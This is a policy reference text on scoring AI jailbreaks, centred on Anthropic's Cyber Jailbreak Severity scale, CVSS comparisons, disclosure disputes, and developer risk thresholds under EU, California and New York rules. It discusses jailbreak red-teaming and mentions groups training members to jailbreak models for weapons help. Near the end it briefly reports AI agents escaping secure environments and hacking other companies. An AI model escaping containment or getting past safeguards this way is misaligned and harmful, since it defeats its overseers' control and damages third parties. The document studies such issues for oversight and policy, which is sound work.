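A jailbreak that could find the Log4Shell flaw would have become much less dangerous within a month. On 1 December 2021, it would have given an attacker knowledge of a flaw that hardly anyone knew about. The flaw became public on 9 December, and security companies released scanners for it within days. By the end of the month, attackers were exploiting it on a huge scale with publicly available code, so the same jailbreak would have added very little. CJS levels measure only what the jailbreak adds, and the flaw itself had become more dangerous over those weeks. An official who read CJS-0 as "this flaw is harmless" would therefore be badly wrong.

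The timing of a review can affect the score because Anthropic compares a jailbreak with the tools available when someone assesses it, not when someone discovers or reports it. If a developer took three months to score a report, a newer model from another company might by then be able to do the same thing, and the developer could honestly give a lower score than it would have given on the first day. The ban on lowering a level helps only once an initial score exists. A simple remedy would be to compare the jailbreak with the tools available on the date of the report.

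The baseline also includes other companies' commercial models, which could make the reasoning circular. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models, and both models will help find the same serious flaw. Each developer could call its own problem minor because attackers can use the other's model. Both would be right about the extra risk from their own model, but the public would face a danger that neither had rated as serious and that they could remove by acting together. Open-weight models are different because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, so their release permanently lowers the scores of later jailbreaks.

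Anthropic uses much the same baseline to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It aims to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, and treats searching for easier ones as low-risk. As competing models improve, Anthropic can allow more requests and give lower ratings to jailbreaks that unlock them. This helps defenders, but a mistake about what other models can do would weaken both the safeguard and the rating of any jailbreak that got past it.

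The emphasis on experts is also debatable. A jailbreak that taught thousands of beginners to carry out mediocre attacks might cause more damage than one that saved a few professionals some time. Mitchell reports that Anthropic gives this some weight, since a jailbreak can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. Still, the top score for capability gain goes to expert-level output or help that speeds up experts.

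### Harms and circumstances outside the scale

The CJS scale covers only cyber misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and design explosives. Such a jailbreak would have no CJS level, however dangerous, unless it also helped with hacking. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for many leading developers. Both support the scale and want developers to write similar ones for other catastrophic risks.

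Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest why cyber came first. Anthropic lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Anthropic runs a programme only for selected researchers, who may not disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's action in June, not to a difference in how severe the risks are. This is their inference, but it fits the order of events.

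Resilient Cyber points out that the danger also depends on where a company has installed the model. A jailbreak may make a customer-service chatbot write something embarrassing, but the same jailbreak could be far worse in an agent that can change a company's live computer systems. None of the four axes covers what the model can access or what it can do without human approval. Anthropic could hardly score this for every customer in advance, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most organisations never adjusted the ratings of ordinary software flaws in this way.

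### Why secrecy lowers a score

The discoverability axis gives a technique full points if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is reasonable because criminals can use a published technique the same day. But it also lets a researcher raise a finding's severity rating by publishing it, and a developer keep the rating low by keeping the researcher quiet.

Anthropic's cyber programme gives researchers little financial reason to publish early, because it pays nothing either way. Reputation might be a stronger motive if the field comes to treat a CJS-4 as a mark of skill. Linking payment to the final level would strengthen the incentive to publish early. A programme could avoid this by basing credit and payment on the other three axes and using discoverability only to decide how urgently to fix the jailbreak.

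The developer's incentive may be more important. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's programme for reporting biological and chemical jailbreaks also puts all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. If companies extended the CJS approach to those risks, such agreements would help keep scores low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep a dangerous technique private while the developer fixes the weakness. They object to permanent secrecy and to terms that leave researchers unsure whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

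A secret technique may not stay secret for long. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If outsiders can find so many this way, one researcher's promise of silence does little to stop an attacker from finding the same technique or a similar one.

Anthropic's wording doesn't settle how to score an easily found technique that one researcher has reported in confidence. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets full points if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. This one meets both descriptions. Microsoft's DREAD, an older method for rating software threats, also scored discoverability. Critics said this rewarded secrecy, and some organisations either dropped the score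 or always gave it the maximum.

### The comparison with CVSS

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for rating flaws in ordinary software. Before CVSS, software companies and security firms rated flaws on their own incompatible scales. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and officials that advises the US president, commissioned a common scale and published it in 2005. The council then handed it to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association whose members respond to computer break-ins at companies, universities and governments. FIRST has maintained and revised it since.

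CVSS gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access or user help it requires, and how far it would let the attacker read or alter data or shut down a system. These are properties of the flaw itself and are meant to stay constant over time. Log4Shell received a base score of 10 in December 2021 and still has it, whereas the rating of the jailbreak in Anthropic's example falls to CJS-0.

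CVSS does account for time, but separately from its permanent base score. In version 3.1, which was current when Log4Shell appeared, a scorer could adjust the base score for whether working attack code existed, whether a fix was available and how well confirmed the reports were. These adjustments could lower the score but never raise it. An organisation could then adjust the score further for its own systems. Readers can see the base score and the adjustments side by side.

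Every part of a CJS rating can change over time. Capability gain changes with every new tool, and discoverability changes when someone publishes the technique, so a CJS-3 from July 2026 and one from a year later would be judged against different baselines. This is reasonable because the danger a jailbreak adds depends on what other tools are available, whereas a software flaw has technical properties that hold regardless of what other products exist. Even so, a published CJS level would mean little without its date and a list of the tools the reviewer used for comparison.

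People disagree about CVSS scores even though most of the properties they measure are technical and stable. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) and found that they applied some of the system's measures inconsistently to common types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings. Most participants knew about the system's problems and still found it useful.

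Reviewers using the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale have to judge how much a result would help an expert and how easily a stranger could find a technique. The published draft doesn't show whether two reviewers would agree. Anthropic and its partners could test this with little effort by giving the same twenty reports to several teams, including some outside the companies, and comparing the scores before anyone relies on them.

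Even a consistent score can be a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. For years, US federal agencies set their repair deadlines mainly by CVSS scores, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since replaced that approach with a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. CVSS base scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether the affected machine faces the internet and how much an organisation depends on it. The CJS scale is meant to reflect some of the practical threat by including ease of weaponization and discoverability, but it does not account for whether criminals are using the jailbreak.

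Other jailbreak scores work differently. 0DIN, a programme started by Mozilla, pays researchers for flaws in AI models. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that depends on how many models and companies a technique affects, how well it works across subjects and how dangerous the answers are. The test subjects include biological weapons. A technique is rated as more serious if it works on many companies' models, whereas the CJS score can fall to zero if other models give the same help. The two systems could therefore rank the same jailbreaks in nearly opposite orders.

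### Who decides when researchers and developers disagree

Researchers can submit Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform that passes security findings to companies, and Anthropic reviews them. If a researcher rates a jailbreak CJS-3 and Anthropic rates it CJS-1, the researcher can argue with Anthropic or complain in public, but Anthropic's draft scale offers no appeal and names nobody to settle the dispute.

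Anthropic would also have much of the evidence. The researcher can show what the model wrote and how many attempts it took. Only the developer can run the model with its safeguards switched off or check whether other users have tried the same technique. It can also pay specialists to compare the result with what other models produce. Capability gain is the score that most affects the severity rating, and a zero would be hard for an outsider with one commercial account to challenge.

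Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that FAR.AI has personal contacts at several developers and works with many of them before they release new models. Gleave finds that companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are, decide on their own when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Each company grades jailbreaks by its own rules, which it often keeps private, so one developer might put a jailbreak in its top category when another would barely react to it.

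Researchers without contacts can have trouble getting any rating. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, and received only an automated reply. The report included screenshots of several very harmful answers and partly redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a highly destructive chemical weapon. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programmes for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a technique. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only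 a few examples.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers have reasons to underrate what outsiders find. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood testing, and a serious rating is embarrassing. A written record of a known danger might also help someone who later sued the company for negligence. Researchers, in turn, have reasons to overrate their findings, since a severe rating brings more attention and sometimes more money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work in the field that would benefit from better reporting channels, and they rely largely on their own experience rather than a count of disputed ratings. Their experience shows that disputes happen and that the developer has the last word, but not how often the developer is wrong.

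Under the proposal, every developer would publish criteria detailed enough for a specialist to apply independently. A researcher who disagreed with a rating could then appeal to an outside expert. The developer could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and the published statistics would show how often it did so. This would be a small burden for a company whose ratings were usually fair.

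In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, score them, notify all the affected companies and government bodies at once, and give the companies a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has done something similar for software since 1988. It takes reports of flaws and coordinates fixes among the affected companies, none of which can suppress a finding indefinitely. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, though it depends on developers choosing to respond.

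Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept companies helping to write the scale, and would still have all the leading developers contribute to the clearinghouse's scoring criteria. They object to companies applying the scale to their own models with nobody checking the result, a problem the CJS draft does not yet address.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, proposed a CVSS-style scale for rating jailbreaks (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 10 November 2026). It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. Ferreira's headline does not mention discoverability, but that is too little evidence to conclude that the Forum removed it. If it did, researchers could no longer raise a score by publishing, and developers could no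 longer lower one by insisting on secrecy.

The Forum has a wider membership than the drafting partners Anthropic named in the summer. It includes OpenAI, for example, which Anthropic did not name. A common rating would also be useful to members. They have agreed to exchange safety information, and a warning about a jailbreak is easier to act on if the sender and the recipient mean the same thing by "critical". According to the Forum, every member has published a frontier AI framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, so each already has to decide when a failure of its safeguards is serious.

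If the Forum measures capability gain as Anthropic did, open-weight models will also affect the scores, whether or not their developers had any say in the scale's design. A new open-weight release could immediately lower the rating of a member's jailbreak from serious to minor.

FIRST, which maintains CVSS, is also an association, and some of its members work for software companies whose products receive scores. But many others defend hospitals, banks, universities or governments that use those products, and they suffer if a rating is too low. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, gets its funding from the developers whose safeguards the new scale would rate. Resilient Cyber warned in the summer that a scale owned by such companies would have trouble gaining trust. It suggested moving the work to an established security organisation, preferably OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of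 the most serious software risks.

OWASP already has a draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers tampering with training data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The Resilient Cyber article acknowledges a bias, since its writer is a founding member of that project. The other founders include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so developers would still be involved if the work moved to OWASP. They would work alongside representatives of NIST, the NSA, CISA and JP Morgan, who have less reason to want a low score.

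## Developers' own risk thresholds in European and American law

The jailbreak scales are still voluntary, but some of the capability thresholds that developers set in their frontier AI frameworks now have legal force. Developers began publishing these frameworks in 2023. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its framework, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In the European Union, a developer can use its framework to help show that it complies with the AI Act. In all these places, developers still set most of the thresholds themselves.

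### From company policy to shared definitions

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in 2023 that developers set their own risk thresholds. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more made the same promise later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

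The documents vary a good deal. METR found that nine of the twelve include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a model's release, and eight include conditions for halting its development. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives common names to the parts of a framework and describes two thresholds that apply in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", is an ordinary capability threshold, such as Google's "Critical Capability Levels" or Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds". If a model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards and then applies the second threshold by deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it.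 Testing can help determine whether a model has reached the first threshold, but the decision about remaining risk is largely a matter of judgment. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum compared its six members' cyber thresholds and found two recurring criteria. A model meets the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it carries out whole attacks by itself. The Forum called this an emerging consensus in the cybersecurity community, although its report drew on discussions among experts at its own member firms. It also acknowledged that nobody had defined "significant" help, so each developer must use its own judgment. Most of the thresholds concern low-skilled attackers and leave out expert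 groups, which may be capable of the greatest harm.

These reports could gain some legal weight. California requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. In its explanation, a Forum member could cite a report it helped write.

### One biological threshold in two versions

Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold for models that would help a relative beginner make a biological weapon. In the versions that METR compared in December 2025, they differed on almost every detail:

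| | Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | OpenAI, "High" |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known biological and chemical threats |
| What they can then do | Create or obtain the weapon, and deploy it | Create the threat |
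| Amount of help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Baseline | Fixed at 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |

A model that could coach a chemistry graduate through making a known nerve agent, but could not help with dispersing it, would probably cross OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic could argue that the model had not crossed its own, because the graduate could not deploy the weapon. The companies' baselines also differ, so a model that gave no more help than the tools of 2023 would add nothing under Anthropic's baseline but might add something under OpenAI's.

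Developers can use the same label for different levels of risk. Microsoft rates a model "critical" if it significantly helps a low-skilled person develop and deliver a known weapon, while OpenAI rates a model that gives novices similar help "high". OpenAI reserves "critical" for models that let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the engineering or synthesis work without human intervention.

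Cyber thresholds differ in what they measure as well as in wording. Amazon asks whether a model gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them. One of Meta's thresholds is an outcome, the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. A model might cross Amazon's threshold by helping a person with one difficult step, long before it could carry out the whole takeover. Meta also includes widespread economic damage from scams, which Amazon's threshold does not mention.

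Companies may have good reasons to word their thresholds differently, since their products and customers differ. But an official who learns that two models are both below their developers' thresholds can't conclude that they are equally safe.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which could cause harm on a large scale. These companies, called providers, must assess and reduce such "systemic" risks, and a code of practice explains how. The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, most of them academics or policy researchers, to lead the drafting. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on successive drafts, and the Commission published the final text in July 2025.

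Model providers also attended separate workshops with the experts, because they would have to follow the code. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors corporate lobbying, objected that this gave them privileged access. The experts wrote the text, so the providers had less control than the companies that drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, but they had more opportunity than most participants to tell the experts what they would accept.

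The code leaves the main choice about thresholds to providers. Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, requires a provider to define tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The model described at the start of this reference broke into thirty of fifty practice networks. Its developer could set the next tier at thirty-five or at forty-nine. Both are measurable and the model has reached neither, but the second would let it improve much further before it triggered any new safeguards.

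A provider that signs the code must give its framework to the Commission's AI Office, whose staff can question a tier that looks too high. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers therefore have less freedom to choose their tiers than Measure 4.1 alone suggests, though how much less depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff and is willing to argue about technical details.

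Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate their compliance another way. Mistral and Meta had both released open-weight models, so open-weight developers were divided. No leading Chinese open-weight developer was among the first signatories.

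### The European standards committee

The AI Act also relies on technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write many of them through a joint committee called JTC 21. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so the committee's members have considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

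In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, while 9 per cent came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four representatives. The Observatory argued that a body so dominated by business should not settle questions about fundamental rights.

Several checks are meant to limit companies' influence over the standards. Members take part through national standards bodies, which vote on the final text, so a company with four employees on the committee does not have four votes. European law requires standards organisations to involve consumers, trade unions and small businesses. The Commission also decides whether companies that follow a finished standard are presumed to comply with the law. But these checks come mostly after the drafting, which takes years of meetings. Because attendance is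 largely unpaid, a small charity may struggle to send even one person to meetings that Microsoft can pay four people to attend.

The committee's work under the Act mainly concerns "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, not frontier developers' biological and cyber thresholds. The count is good evidence of who can afford to help write European standards, but it is little evidence of who influenced Measure 4.1.

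### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader safety bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53 (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An expert group he had convened recommended that the state "trust but verify" what developers reported. Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines in July 2025, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Technology companies lobbied over the text, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) reports that the lobbying weakened it. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

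California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, are "large frontier developers" and must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects. One subject is the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. The act does not specify any capability thresholds. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators called frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily.

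The legislature did define the harm that the thresholds should address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same figures. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had set a much higher figure, describing large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars.

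Legislators also chose a stricter baseline than some developers use. The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (the act's term for a broadly trained general-purpose AI model). It would therefore exclude a weapon recipe in a public textbook but still cover one that people could get only from another company's chatbot. Microsoft includes existing open-weight models in its baseline, and Meta includes other frontier models. It is unclear what would happen if a developer based its thresholds on a looser baseline than the act's. The state might argue that the framework did not properly address catastrophic risk, while the developer could reply that the act lets it define its own thresholds.

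Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of revenue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what breaking a framework would involve. Vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. The attorney general can check whether a developer kept a promise to stop training when a model passes a particular test, but a promise to "consider appropriate measures" hardly limits the developer at all.

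Incidents are easier to define, but the act covers few of them. Developers must report unauthorised changes to a model's parameters, theft of the parameters, and loss of control of a model when these cause death or bodily injury. A model that broke into another company's computers and injured nobody could easily fall outside these categories. Pho reports that the act did not cover a hack by an OpenAI model, and that Wiener considers the omission a mistake.

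SB 53 partly fits the former congressional staffer's prediction that large companies might want the law to codify what they already do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks long before the act required them. But the revenue limit spares most smaller competitors the main compliance cost. A developer with revenue of $50 million that crossed the computing threshold would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it would not need a framework. SB 53 is therefore a weak example of raising rivals' costs. When the state recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model, it must consult the "open-source community", along with academics, industry and other governments' agencies. This gives open-weight developers a formal way to comment on who falls under the act, though not on how any company sets its thresholds.

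The best argument for this approach is that legislators did not know enough to write the thresholds themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, which officials can use to write better rules later. Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome: one author to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another author to the California office that receives the incident reports.

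Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, doubts that the state can verify enough. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies begin a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the resulting standards. Those standards could still draw on companies' existing commitments, but an agency would choose which of them became the minimum for every company.

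### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Much of the final text repeats SB 53 almost word for word, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its reference to thresholds that the developer uses. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omitted third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines.

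New York gave officials more power than California did in some respects:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets capability thresholds | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or reasonably believes, that one occurred |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
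| Who can add reporting duties | Mainly the legislature | A new state office, by regulation |

The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay for it in shares that the department sets. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, they cannot operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share. Paying for the office does not give developers a vote in its decisions, because the department's officials write the rules.

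New York's AI oversight office is small so far. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Two months later, the state attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois has also enacted a law on frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two. As more states copy the model, the wording of company frameworks matters more because it determines what several attorneys general can enforce.

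### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI tested how much the frameworks commit companies to. They scored the twelve companies that METR lists on 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

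Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51 per cent if it adopted the best practice already in use at any of the twelve on each criterion, so companies could improve a great deal without developing new practices. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest for governance, at 20 per cent against 75 per cent.

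Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk threshold, the level of risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The scores rate companies' documents, and a company's actual risk management may be better or worse than its document suggests. The researchers also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledged that the scoring involved judgment. Someone who thought nuclear power was a poor model for AI might choose different criteria and get a different ranking. But the documents are what SB 53 makes enforceable, so their vagueness is a serious problem even if companies behave better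 than they promise.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting their parameters from theft. Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the conduct of all sixteen companies, using information they had made public by the end of 2024.

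The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The average for protecting model parameters was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero there. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent.

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, which may explain part of the low score for protecting parameters. Some of the sixteen companies also don't mainly develop models, so the commitment to protect parameters did not suit them well. The Forum members' lead could mean they take safety more seriously, or that they publish more and the commitments suited their business better. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because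 the White House neither created a way to monitor them nor asked for a report on what each company had done.

SB 53 corrects some of this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and by penalising false statements. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found remains, because the state enforces commitments that developers still write themselves.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

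A developer can also change its commitments. In December 2025, Anthropic's framework was one of the eight in which METR found conditions for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the public might be less safe. Its earlier framework already allowed it to reconsider some safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

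SB 53 was in force by then, but it did not prevent the change. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't require the state to approve the change, or the new version to be as strict as the old one.

The order of events can therefore decide whether a developer breaks the law. For example, a framework might require the company to stop training if a model can design a new pathogen. If tests in March show that the model is close, the company can delete the requirement in April, publish its reasons, and continue training when the model reaches the threshold in May. It will have complied with its framework throughout, because it removed the requirement before the model reached the threshold. If it instead continued training in May without having changed the text, the attorney general could seek a fine.

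There are good reasons to let developers revise their frameworks. A threshold written in 2023 may rest on a test that every model now passes, or on a threat that experts no longer consider realistic. If companies could never relax a promise, they would probably promise less. The duty to publish a justification is an improvement, because Stelling and colleagues had found that some companies weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, so outsiders could not tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat.

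But a published justification restrains a company only if customers, employees or officials act on it. A legislature could go further by letting developers tighten a threshold at once but requiring several months' notice before they loosen one. It could also bar them from applying the looser threshold to a model already in training. Such a rule would have left Anthropic free to change its policy and given California time to respond.

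California may stop letting developers choose their own risk thresholds. In November 2026 a state report, written with advice from four outside experts, recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and that the state could order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to act on these recommendations and decide who writes the standards and how strict they are. Until it does, a large developer in California can still decide what to promise about dangerous capabilities, though it must keep those promises.

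## The White House accord and proposals for government-written standards

No federal law requires a developer to evaluate an AI model's risks before releasing it, as Hamza Chaudhry notes in the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Federal officials can test unreleased models only with developers' permission, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. That autumn, campaigners, a senior senator and two large developers proposed firmer measures. Most wanted more outside testing, but they disagreed about who should decide what counts as dangerous.

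### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. The administration placed it inside NIST, which writes measurement standards for industry and has no power to regulate AI developers, so the institute had to ask them for access to their models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would provide major new models before and after their public release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1.

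President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also took on testing foreign models, including Chinese ones. The voluntary agreements continued after the change of government. In 2026 CAISI signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. On the same day, Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute that was deliberately broader in scope.

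These agreements give CAISI's testers access to unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which few outsiders get. But CAISI depends on the company for that version of the model and for much of the information needed to run it properly. It may also depend on companies for computing power, which Anthropic promised to supply after the June shutdown. A developer that disliked a result could stop cooperating, although the export controls on Fable 5 gave every developer a reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department.

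It is less clear what CAISI may publish. NIST's 2024 announcement covered access and feedback but set no rule about which findings would become public. CEPA reports that both the US and the UK reviewed Fable 5 before its release. A published review would have let outsiders compare the testers' opinion with the decision Lutnick made three days after the launch. Instead, Anthropic, which was trying to get its product back on sale, told the public what CAISI's researchers thought of the safeguards.

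*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House's own framework for evaluating frontier models is also private. Independent scientists therefore cannot check whether it measures the models well.

### The accord of 29 September

Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments, reached the internet and hacked into other companies. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to refer to AI as "Super Intelligence", the term the accord is named after.

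Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them, although Anthropic had named both as partners in drafting its jailbreak scale. The accord calls for four layers of control at each company:

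1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
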